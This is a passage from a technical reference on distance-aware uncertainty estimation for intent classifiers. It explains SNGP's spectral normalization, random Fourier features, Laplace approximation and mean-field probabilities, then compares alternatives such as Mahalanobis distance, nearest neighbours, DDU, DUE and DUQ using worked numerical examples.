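The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and twelve blocks, the encoder can multiply a distance by anything from 0.28 to 3.1. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the range is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ to 3,000, which is so wide that the only way to know how well such a network preserves distances is to measure it.

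Spectral normalization controls $\alpha$ through the weights. In a simple block, $g(x) = a(\mathbf{W}x + \mathbf{b})$, where $a$ is an activation function such as ReLU that never increases distances. The block's stretch is therefore at most the *spectral norm* of $\mathbf{W}$, its largest singular value. Computing this value exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it by *power iteration*. Starting from a vector $\mathbf{u}$, one iteration computes

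$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{u}}{\lVert \mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{u} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{W} \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{W} \mathbf{v} \rVert}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{W} \mathbf{v}$$

Repeated multiplication gives increasing weight to the direction that $\mathbf{W}$ stretches most, so $\hat\lambda$ approaches the spectral norm. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound $c$, the training step replaces $\mathbf{W}$ with $c\,\mathbf{W}/\hat\lambda$. Otherwise it leaves $\mathbf{W}$ unchanged.

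For example, suppose $\mathbf{W}$ stretches one axis of a plane by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. Starting from the diagonal between the axes, power iteration estimates the norm as 2.864 after one iteration and 2.998 after two. With $c = 0.95$ and the exact norm of 3, the rescaled matrix multiplies the axes by 0.95 and 0.317. The first estimate is too low, so using it would leave a norm of 0.995, above the bound of 0.95. Liu and colleagues nevertheless find one iteration per training step sufficient. The software can start from the previous step's vector, and the weights change only slightly between steps.

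If the bound $c$ is very small, each block does little more than copy its input and the network cannot learn much, but if $c$ is large, the lower limit on distances disappears. Liu and colleagues recommend trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2, and choosing the smallest that preserves the original network's accuracy. For the dense layers of a transformer, they find values between 0.95 and 1 suitable.

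Liu and colleagues' image classifier needed $c = 6$, for which the inequality gives no lower limit. They point out that a bound below 1 is sufficient but not necessary to preserve distances. They also suggest that spectral normalization may control convolutional layers imprecisely, or that another mechanism may be at work.

### Random Fourier features

An exact Gaussian process is hard to use as the last layer of a large classifier for two reasons. First, it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. For the 15,000 training utterances of CLINC150, the matrix has 225 million entries. Second, the simple formulas for a Gaussian process's predictions in regression do not apply to classification, because class labels do not have Gaussian noise.

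SNGP solves the first problem with *random Fourier features*. It turns the representation $h(x)$ into a vector of $D$ cosines:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\, \cos\bigl(\mathbf{W}_L h(x) + \mathbf{b}_L\bigr)$$

Before training, the software draws each entry of $\mathbf{W}_L$ from a standard normal distribution and each entry of $\mathbf{b}_L$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. The constant $\sigma$ is the *kernel amplitude*. The logit for intent $k$ is a weighted sum of the cosines, $\phi(x)^\top \beta_k$. Training adjusts only the output weights $\beta_k$ and the encoder, so $\mathbf{W}_L$ and $\mathbf{b}_L$ keep their initial values.

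These features work because their inner products approximate the RBF kernel. Take two representations $h$ and $h'$, an amplitude of 1, and a single cosine with random weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$. A standard identity gives

$$2\cos(\mathbf{w}^\top h + b)\cos(\mathbf{w}^\top h' + b) = \cos\bigl(\mathbf{w}^\top(h - h')\bigr) + \cos\bigl(\mathbf{w}^\top(h + h') + 2b\bigr)$$

The last term averages to zero over all possible offsets. The term before it averages to $\exp(-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 / 2)$ over all possible $\mathbf{w}$, which is the RBF kernel. The inner product $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$ averages $D$ such samples, so it approximates the kernel when $D$ is large. If training changed $\mathbf{W}_L$, the inner product would no longer approximate this kernel.

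The random-feature approximation adds some noise to the kernel. For two distant representations, the true kernel value is almost 0, but the inner product of their 2,048 random features typically differs from it by about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the random features closely followed an exact Gaussian process but added periodic ripples.

Because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, doubling the length of a representation cannot double all the logits, although it can in an ordinary last layer. A developer can obtain other kernels from the same design by changing the activation function and the distribution of the frozen weights.

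### The Laplace approximation

The random features make the last layer a linear model with a finite number of weights. Its uncertainty depends on how precisely the training data determine those weights. SNGP estimates the uncertainty in the weights with the *Laplace approximation*, which treats them as having a Gaussian distribution centered on their trained values.

For a single weight, training finds the value with the highest posterior probability. Near this peak, the logarithm of the probability looks like an upside-down parabola, which is the shape of a Gaussian's logarithm. The flatter the parabola, the larger the variance, because more values of the weight fit the data almost equally well.

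With many weights, a matrix describes the curvature in every direction. This is the *precision matrix*, the inverse of the covariance matrix. For intent $k$ it is

$$\hat{\mathbf{\Sigma}}_k^{-1} = s\,\mathbf{I} + \sum_{i} w_{ik}\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad w_{ik} = p_{ik} - p_{ik}^2 = p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})$$

where $\phi_i$ contains the features of training example $i$, $p_{ik}$ is its predicted probability of intent $k$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight it receives. The constant $s$, called the *ridge*, represents the prior. Each example adds precision in the direction of its own features. The variance of the logit for a new input is then

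$$\text{var}_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top\, \hat{\mathbf{\Sigma}}_k\, \phi(x)$$

The variance for an input is low when its features resemble those of many training examples and high when they point in a direction uncommon in the training data.

This calculation covers only uncertainty about the output weights. It treats the encoder as fixed and correct, although a different random start might have led to a different encoder, so Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGPs when there is enough compute.

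### A variance worked by hand

The variance formula uses features, but an equivalent form uses distances. To keep the arithmetic simple, give every training example a weight of 1 instead of $p(1-p)$, as in regression with squared error. A standard matrix identity then turns the variance into

$$\text{var}(x) = \frac{1}{s}\Bigl[k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (\mathbf{K} + s\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}\Bigr]$$

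where $\mathbf{k}$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and the training examples, and $\mathbf{K}$ those between the training examples themselves. The factor $1/s$ is the same for every input, so the example below leaves it out.

Suppose that a representation is a single number, the two training examples have representations 0 and 1, the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, and the ridge is 0.1. The two training examples are 1 apart, so their kernel value is 0.607, and the matrix to invert is

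$$\mathbf{K} + 0.1\,\mathbf{I} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A new input at 0.5 has a kernel value of $\exp(-0.125) = 0.882$ with both examples. Because the two values are equal, the subtracted term simplifies to $2 \times 0.882^2 / (1.1 + 0.607) = 0.913$. The variance is therefore $1 - 0.913$, or about 0.09.

An input at 2 has kernel values of 0.135 and 0.607. The matrix has a determinant of $1.1^2 - 0.607^2 = 0.842$, so the subtracted term is

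$$\frac{1.1\,(0.135^2 + 0.607^2) - 2 \times 0.607 \times 0.135 \times 0.607}{0.842} = 0.386$$

and the variance is 0.61. At 5, both kernel values are almost 0, and the variance is 1.00.

The same matrix gives the average logit, $\mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K} + s\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, where $\mathbf{y}$ contains the training targets. The table uses a target of −1 for the example at 0 ("check balance") and +1 for the example at 1 ("transfer money").

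| Position | Kernel value with 0 | Kernel value with 1 | Average logit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The input at 0.5 is familiar but ambiguous, and the input at 5 is unfamiliar. Both conditions produce the same average logit here, so only the variance distinguishes the two inputs.

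In classification, the weights $p(1-p)$ can greatly reduce these differences. If the trained network gives both examples a probability of 0.99, each has a weight of only 0.0099, so the ridge of 0.1 acts like a ridge of about 10. The variances at 0.5, 2 and 5 become 0.87, 0.97 and 1.00, in the same order but much closer together. Reducing the ridge to 0.001, the value Liu and colleagues use, brings the effective ridge back to about 0.1 and the variances back to those in the table.

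### Training and prediction step by step

Before training, the software draws and freezes the random weights of the last layer. Each training step then does the following:

1. It takes a batch of labelled utterances, computes their logits, and measures the log loss, also called cross-entropy.
2. It updates the encoder and the output weights by gradient descent.
3. It estimates the spectral norm of each constrained weight matrix and rescales the matrix if the estimate exceeds $c$.
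4. In the last epoch (the final pass through the training data), it adds the batch's terms to the precision matrix.

After the last step, the software inverts the precision matrix once and stores the result. It no longer needs the training examples.

The precision matrix has to be computed in the last epoch because the encoder changes throughout training, which makes features from earlier epochs out of date. Strictly, the encoder should be frozen while the matrix is computed, but Liu and colleagues found that freezing it made no significant difference, probably because the representations had almost stopped changing by then.

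Liu and colleagues also describe a moving average, which suits very large datasets and continuous streams of data. After each batch, it multiplies the old precision matrix by 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the new terms. This can go wrong on a small dataset such as CLINC150, where one pass takes only 59 batches of 256 utterances. Over a single pass that starts from the ridge, the average shrinks every data term to about a thousandth but leaves 94% of the ridge. A ridge of 0.001 then has roughly the effect of a ridge of 1 in the exact sum, which would make the variances more similar across inputs. The exact sum avoids this and requires no more computation. They warn that the moving average's settings can affect the matrix in complicated ways, and recommend testing them on the data at hand.

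To make a prediction, the model encodes the utterance as a representation, which the frozen layer turns into cosines. The output weights give the average logits, and the covariance matrix gives their variance. The model then combines the averages and variances into class probabilities.

### From variance to probabilities

The last layer gives each logit a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance. The class probabilities should be the softmax output averaged over these distributions, but this average has no exact formula.

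One solution is to draw random logits from the distribution, apply the softmax to each draw, and average the results. Liu and colleagues used ten draws in 2020. The draws take little computation because, unlike the passes of Monte Carlo dropout, they do not rerun the encoder.

In 2022 they switched to a formula that needs no random draws, known as the *mean-field approximation*:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\text{var}(x)}}\right)$$

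The variance acts like a temperature that differs between inputs. The banking assistant's logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a softmax confidence of 0.936. With a variance of 1, the formula divides the logits by 1.18, and the confidence falls to 0.899. It falls to 0.702 with a variance of 10 and to 0.464 with a variance of 100. Liu and colleagues found that the formula and random sampling performed similarly.

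The factor $\pi/8$ comes from classification with two classes, as Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, explain. With two classes, the probability is a sigmoid function of a single logit. The sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ once its argument is multiplied by $\sqrt{\pi/8}$, which gives both curves the same slope at zero. The average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian has an exact formula:

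$$\int \Phi(z)\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu, \sigma^2)\, dz = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the Gaussian's mean and variance. Replacing $\Phi$ with the sigmoid puts $\pi/8$ in front of the variance.

Using the same division inside a softmax with 150 classes is a further approximation. Mucsányi and colleagues avoid it by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid or $\Phi$ applied to each logit separately, then dividing the results by their sum. The average for each class is then accurate, although the final division is still approximate. They tested this with SNGP and other methods on image datasets and obtained better uncertainty estimates than from softmax sampling. They also point out that sampling to a given accuracy takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

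Variance alone rarely makes a confident prediction uniform, because the variance has a maximum. In the kernel form, it approaches $\sigma^2/s$ far from the data. With an amplitude of 0.1 and a ridge of 0.001, the maximum is 10, which divides the logits by only 2.2. A nearly uniform prediction also requires the average logits to approach zero, as they do in the worked example at position 5.

### The kernel amplitude

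The kernel amplitude $\sigma$ scales the variance. A larger amplitude makes every prediction less confident, much as a higher temperature does, so $\sigma$ strongly affects calibration. Liu and colleagues choose it by minimising the log loss on held-out in-domain data, which requires no out-of-domain examples. The best values ranged from 0.001 for a model of bacterial DNA to 20 for a classifier of small photographs.

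The amplitude has little effect on detection because AUROC depends only on the order of the variances, and multiplying them all by the same number preserves that order. With a fixed ridge, changing the amplitude does not scale every variance by exactly the same factor. In the worked example, doubling the amplitude changes the variances from 0.09, 0.61 and 1.00 to 0.18, 2.26 and 4.00, but their order remains the same.

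A detector that uses softmax confidence is slightly more sensitive to amplitude, because confidence combines the variance with the logits. For example, a familiar but somewhat ambiguous utterance might have logits of 2 and 0 and a variance of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has logits of 3 and 0 and a variance of 1. Their confidences are 0.877 and 0.927, so the familiar utterance looks more uncertain. If an increase in amplitude multiplies both variances by 100, the confidences become 0.711 and 0.616, and the unfamiliar utterance looks more uncertain.

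The amplitude therefore adjusts the balance between distance from the decision boundary and distance from the data. Such reversals should be uncommon, because inputs far from the data tend to have both small logits and a high variance. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the amplitude generally had no significant effect on out-of-domain detection.

### The Dempster-Shafer score

A detector can also use the size of the logits directly. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the *Dempster-Shafer score* is

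$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The score comes from evidential deep learning, which treats each exponential as an amount of evidence for a class. The uncertainty is close to 1 when the total evidence is small and approaches 0 as the evidence grows.

With 150 intents and every logit at 0, the exponentials add up to 150, and the score is 150/300, or 0.5. If every logit is 10, the score is about 0.00005. Softmax confidence is 1/150 in both cases.

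The score also separates the two utterances from the start of this reference that had the same softmax confidence of 0.936. The one with logits of 4, 1 and 0 scores 0.05, and the one with logits of −6, −9 and −10, which fits every intent badly, scores 0.999.

Ambiguous requests, by contrast, get a low Dempster-Shafer score. If "Sort out my card payment" has logits of 10 for two intents and 0 for the other 148, its softmax confidence is only 0.498, and a detector using that confidence might flag it as out-of-domain. Its Dempster-Shafer score is 0.003, so the assistant would accept the request and could ask which of the two intents the user meant.

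This works only if the absolute size of the logits is informative. Cross-entropy training does not ensure that, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Unlike an ordinary last layer, the Gaussian process layer pulls the logits towards zero far from the data, which provides a reference point for their size.

Liu and colleagues used the Dempster-Shafer score in their 2020 image experiments. In 2022 they reported softmax confidence in their main results but found that the score generally detected out-of-domain images better. With CIFAR-10 photographs as in-domain data and images of house numbers as out-of-domain data, using the score instead of softmax confidence raised AUROC from 0.960 to 0.984.

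### Settings for BERT

For intent classification, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, on the in-domain part of CLINC150. They used the following settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Spectral norm bound $c$ | 0.95 |
| Layers with spectral normalization | pooler only |
| Power iterations per step | 1 |
| Random features $D$ | 2,048 |
| Kernel length scale | 2.0 |
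| Kernel amplitude $\sigma$ | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 |
| Epochs | 40 |
| Maximum utterance length | 32 tokens |

The main text of the 2020 paper gives 1,024 features for every model with a Gaussian process layer, but its table of settings lists 2,048 for BERT. The 2022 paper has the same discrepancy. The difference probably matters little, since Liu and colleagues found that results varied little between 512 and 2,048 features. The length scale, which sets how far the kernel reaches, was also unimportant, probably because the encoder can adapt to it during training. For a new dataset, they advise tuning only the spectral norm bound and the amplitude.

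The *pooler* is a single dense layer at the end of BERT that turns the vector of a special token at the start of the utterance into the representation used for classification. Liu and colleagues left the transformer layers unconstrained because they judged that pretraining already made BERT good at preserving distances, and that further constraints might reduce accuracy and calibration. SNGP on BERT therefore relies on pretraining for most of its distance preservation.

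### The cost of the covariance matrix

With 2,048 features, one covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries and occupies 17 megabytes at standard precision. Tracking how every output weight varies with every other across 150 intents would require a matrix of about 377 gigabytes. In 2020, Liu and colleagues ignored how weights for different intents vary together and defined a separate matrix for each intent, which takes 2.5 gigabytes for 150 intents.

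The 2022 version uses one matrix for all intents and needs only 17 megabytes. It weights each training example by $p^*(1 - p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the example's highest class probability. Because the resulting variance is the same for every intent, the mean-field formula divides all the logits by the same number. This can lower the classifier's confidence but never changes which intent has the highest probability.

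The shared matrix is a lower bound on the separate covariance matrices, not an upper bound as Liu and colleagues describe it. The highest probability always produces the largest weight, and so the highest precision and the lowest variance. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give weights of 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. The shared matrix therefore makes the model somewhat more confident than the separate ones would, though tuning the amplitude can compensate for much of this.

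At prediction time, computing the variance takes about 4.2 million multiplications, compared with billions for BERT. The measured slowdown was larger than one would expect from these counts. Liu and colleagues recorded 17.36 milliseconds per sentence for SNGP and 10.42 for ordinary BERT.

Some of the extra time probably came from the software. BERT with spectral normalization and an ordinary last layer also took 17.36 milliseconds, even though the normalized weights stay fixed after training and so need no extra computation.

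### Other Gaussian process layers

The Gaussian process layer is a separate component, so researchers can replace it without changing the encoder. The main alternative to random features is *inducing points*, a small number of reference positions that stand in for the training data. The model that van Amersfoort and colleagues applied to the two moons dataset uses this approach. Its usual drawback is that computation grows with the square or cube of the number of points.

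*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, May 2026) introduces a layer that reduces this computation by placing the inducing points on a fixed grid and using the Laplace kernel, $\exp(-\theta\lvert x - y\rvert)$. This kernel is unrelated to the Laplace approximation. The layer rescales each number in the representation to lie between 0 and 1, computes a one-dimensional function of each, and adds up the results.

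Level 1 of the grid has a point at 1/2, level 2 has points at 1/4 and 3/4, and level 3 has points at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. With the two endpoints, $L$ levels have $2^L + 1$ points. Each interior point has a function that is zero outside a small neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods on the same level do not overlap. Any input therefore activates at most one function per level, plus two functions that cover the whole interval.

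For example, an input of 0.3 on a three-level grid activates five of the nine functions: those at 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, and the two general ones. With ten levels, it would activate only 12 of 1,025, so the layer can have a very fine grid with little extra computation. This is possible because, with the Laplace kernel, once the function's values at two neighbouring grid points are known, values outside the interval between them add no information about those inside it.

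SIKA-GP also replaces the Laplace approximation with *variational inference*, which learns a mean and variance for each output weight during training. To make a prediction, the layer draws random values for the active weights several times and averages the results.

Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on CLINC150 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Training took 3.41 minutes per epoch, compared with 6.22 for a similar layer that evaluates every function and 9.35 for an older inducing-point method. All three had similar detection scores.

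The SIKA-GP paper does not compare it with SNGP on this task, and SIKA-GP's speed advantage may not carry over. A seven-level grid applied to all 768 numbers of a BERT representation would have 6,912 active functions per utterance, more than three times SNGP's 2,048 features.

Treating each number separately also weakens distance awareness. Suppose that a representation has two numbers and the training examples lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1). In SIKA-GP, the variance of a logit is the sum of one term for each number, plus a constant. The average variance at the new combinations, (0, 1) and (1, 0), is therefore the same as at the training examples. With the RBF kernel and a ridge of 0.1, the variance is instead 0.50 at each new combination and 0.09 at each training example. The difference could matter for an out-of-domain request that combines familiar elements in a new way, such as a known type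 of account with an unsupported action.

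## How else can a single network measure distance from its training data?

SNGP measures distance with a Gaussian process in the last layer. Other methods use the distance to a class centre, to individual training examples, or to learned reference points. Some of these work on an already trained classifier, and others need a new training run.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that requires no retraining. They pass the training data through a finished classifier once and average the representations $h(x)$ of each class $c$ to get its centre $\mu_c$. They also compute one covariance matrix, which describes how representations vary around their own class centres:

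$$\mathbf{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

The uncertainty of a new input is its squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest centre:

$$u(x) = \min_c\, \bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top \mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1} \bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse covariance matrix shrinks differences in directions where a class naturally varies a lot and magnifies them where it varies little. For example, suppose that a representation has two numbers, the nearest intent has its centre at (0, 0), and the two numbers tend to rise and fall together:

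$$\mathbf{\Sigma} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Utterance | Representation | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 18 | 2 |
| B | (2, −2) | 8 | 8 |

A is the more unusual utterance by Euclidean distance. But A lies along the diagonal on which the intent's utterances are spread, with a variance of 9, and dividing by that variance reduces its distance from 18 to 2. B lies perpendicular to that diagonal, where the variance is only 1, so its distance stays at 8. A detector with a threshold of 5 would accept A and reject B.

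Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection to the softmax. If each class has a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\mathbf{\Sigma}$ and all classes are equally common, the log probability density of a representation $h$ under class $c$ is, apart from a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_c)^\top\mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = \underbrace{\mu_c^\top\mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1}\mu_c}_{\text{an ordinary logit}} \; - \; \tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1}h$$

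The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax but remains in the Mahalanobis distance. Two utterances can therefore have the same softmax confidence at very different distances from the data.

The argument shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but not the converse. Lee and colleagues say only that a softmax classifier's representations might form Gaussian classes.

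Podolskiy and colleagues apply the same formula to utterances. They say it is suitable because intents form tight clusters in a fine-tuned transformer. They measured this in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer pretraining, after fine-tuning it on CLINC150. The similarity between an utterance and its intent's centre averaged 0.96, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The similarity between the centres of different intents averaged 0, so they were roughly at right angles.

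For 150 intents and representations of 768 numbers, the detector stores 150 centres and one matrix of about 590,000 entries in less than 3 megabytes. Scoring an utterance takes about 0.7 million multiplications, a sixth as many as computing SNGP's variance takes.

A developer can also add an intent without retraining. Lee and colleagues compute the new intent's centre and covariance, then average that covariance into the shared matrix. In a system with 150 intents, the new covariance gets a weight of 1/151. This assumes that the encoder already separates the new requests from the old ones, even though it was not trained to do so.

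The original method also combined distances from several layers of the network and, before computing the final score, shifted each input slightly in the direction that reduced its distance. This shift suits images because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Podolskiy and colleagues' formula for utterances includes neither step.

### Corrections to Mahalanobis distance

Squared Mahalanobis distance adds up one term for each direction in the representation. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined these terms for a classifier of small photographs. Unfamiliar images differed from familiar ones mainly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions together made up a large part of the total but contributed similar amounts for both kinds of image.

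Suppose only one of 768 directions distinguishes the intents. If the representations are Gaussian, each of the other 767 adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so together they add about 767, with a standard deviation of 39. If an out-of-domain utterance is five standard deviations from the nearest centre in the useful direction, that direction adds only 25, which is easy to miss amid the random variation from the others.

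*Relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts a second distance, $\text{MD}_0$, which comes from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

$$u(x) = \min_c \,\bigl[\text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\text{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$. In directions that all classes share, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their terms cancel. If the intents in the example have centres at −5 and +5 in the useful direction, an utterance at 0 has a relative distance of 25, while typical in-domain utterances score close to 0. Ren and colleagues interpret the difference as a likelihood ratio that compares how well an input fits one class with how well it fits the training data in general.

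The subtraction can also hide unfamiliar inputs. If an utterance is ten standard deviations from the data in a direction that all intents share, both distances grow by 100 and the relative distance doesn't change. The score therefore loses distance awareness in some directions but gains sensitivity in those that distinguish the classes.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced a different problem to the lengths of the representations. If the representations of a class were Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. In several image classifiers, however, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Distance therefore increased with the length of an input's representation, whether or not the input was familiar. Almost featureless pictures, such as a plain black square, could pass as familiar because they barely activated the network.

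Their correction divides every representation by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the distances. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this adds no settings to tune. The correction may matter less for intent classifiers. In Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa model, the intent centres all had almost the same length (19.75 ± 0.23).

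### Distance to the nearest training examples

A class centre is a poor summary of an intent whose utterances form several groups. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compare a new input with the training examples themselves. They divide all representations by their lengths, sort the training examples by distance from the new input, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest one:

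$$u(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

This method makes no assumption about the shape of a class's distribution. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their image classifier's representations and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. The method also avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable.

With $k=1$, a single out-of-domain training utterance mislabelled as in-domain would make similar utterances look in-domain too. A larger $k$ avoids this problem, but it must suit the size of the classes. Sun and colleagues used 50 for a dataset with 5,000 images per class and 200 for one with 500 per class. CLINC150 has only 100 training utterances per intent, so the 200th nearest neighbour would usually belong to a different intent.

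The detector must store a representation of every training example. For CLINC150, that is 15,000 vectors, or 46 megabytes. A full search takes about 11.5 million multiplications per utterance, and approximate methods can search far larger collections in milliseconds.

### A separate Gaussian for each class

These scores rely on whatever representation the classifier happened to learn, so feature collapse can defeat them. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) addresses this by training the network with spectral normalization and residual connections, as SNGP does, but with an ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to each class, with its own centre and its own covariance matrix. The score is low when the representation has a high density under the mixture of these Gaussians:

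$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \mathbf{\Sigma}_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, defines DDU's epistemic uncertainty as $-\log q(h)$.

Separate covariances matter when some intents are more varied than others. Suppose each utterance is represented by one number, with a standard deviation of 1 for "report lost card" and 3 for "transfer money". An utterance 3 away from an intent's centre has a density of 0.004 if the intent is "report lost card" and 0.081 if it is "transfer money". With a shared variance, the two densities would be equal.

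Density differs slightly from distance because a wide Gaussian has low density everywhere. An utterance at the centre of "transfer money", a varied intent, has the same density as one 1.5 standard deviations from the centre of "report lost card", a more uniform intent. A single density threshold will therefore reject more requests for varied intents than for uniform ones.

DDU leaves the softmax probabilities alone and uses their entropy to measure ambiguity. An assistant can reject an utterance with low density, ask a question when density and entropy are both high, and act when density is high and entropy is low. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* suggests a density threshold that 99% of the training examples pass, which requires no out-of-domain data. (The sample code in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round and would reject the familiar inputs.)

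The Gaussians could also classify utterances, since each utterance has a density under every intent. The paper advises against this because the best density model is generally not the best-calibrated classifier. The mixture is fitted to the distribution of the representations, whereas a softmax layer is trained to predict labels from them.

With 150 intents and 768-dimensional features, the separate covariance matrices take up 354 megabytes. They also require many examples per class. A class with only 100 utterances has too few to determine a 768-dimensional covariance matrix, and without some correction the matrix has no inverse. Müller and Hein report that nobody had successfully applied such mixtures to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, without changing how the network was trained.

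### A Gaussian process with inducing points

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) is the method most similar to SNGP. It is the constrained Gaussian process model that van Amersfoort and colleagues tested on the two moons dataset in 2021. Like SNGP, it uses spectral normalization, but it approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points instead of random Fourier features.

The inducing points $\mathbf{Z}$ are locations in the representation space. For each class, training learns a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at these points, with mean $\mathbf{m}$ and covariance $\mathbf{S}$. The model then needs only these quantities to make a prediction. For a prior mean of zero, the logit of a new input has mean and variance

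$$\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{K}-\mathbf{S})\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ contains the kernel values between the input and the inducing points, and $\mathbf{K}$ those between the inducing points.

With a single inducing point, an RBF kernel and $S = 0.1$, the variance is $1 - 0.9\,k^2$. It is 0.10 at the inducing point, 0.67 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3. DUE computes class probabilities from 32 random draws of the logits, whereas the 2020 version of SNGP used ten. DUE's uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

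Before training, the software places the inducing points by applying *k-means* to the representations of 1,000 training examples. This algorithm groups data around a chosen number of centres. Training then adjusts the points, the kernel and the encoder together. The objective rewards a good fit to the labels and penalises differences between the prior and the learned distribution at the inducing points.

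Ten inducing points were enough for a dataset of photographs in ten classes, and each training epoch took 3% longer than with a softmax layer. A system with 150 intents would probably need more points. With one point per intent, the stored quantities would take about 14 megabytes, mostly for the covariance matrices.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that inducing points are safer than random features on large datasets. SNGP's last layer has a fixed number of weights, and enough data will determine all of them precisely. Its variance can then shrink even where there are no training examples, because the cosine features never fade to zero. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high after 1,000 training examples but almost zero after a million, while DUE's stayed about the same. A million examples in one dimension is an extreme case, and CLINC150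 has only 15,000 in a much larger space.

### Learned class centres

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) makes distance to a class centre the classifier's output. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced the softmax layer with one radial basis function per class:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert \mathbf{W}_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

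The learned matrix $\mathbf{W}_c$ projects the representation into an $n$-dimensional space for class $c$, $e_c$ is the class centre in that space, and $\sigma$ is a length scale. The network predicts the class with the highest $K_c$, and its uncertainty is high if that value is low. With a length scale of 0.1, a root-mean-square difference of 0.1 per dimension between the projection and the class centre gives a $K_c$ of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01.

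Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not sum to one, so all of them can be low together. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \bigl[\, y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c) \,\bigr]$$

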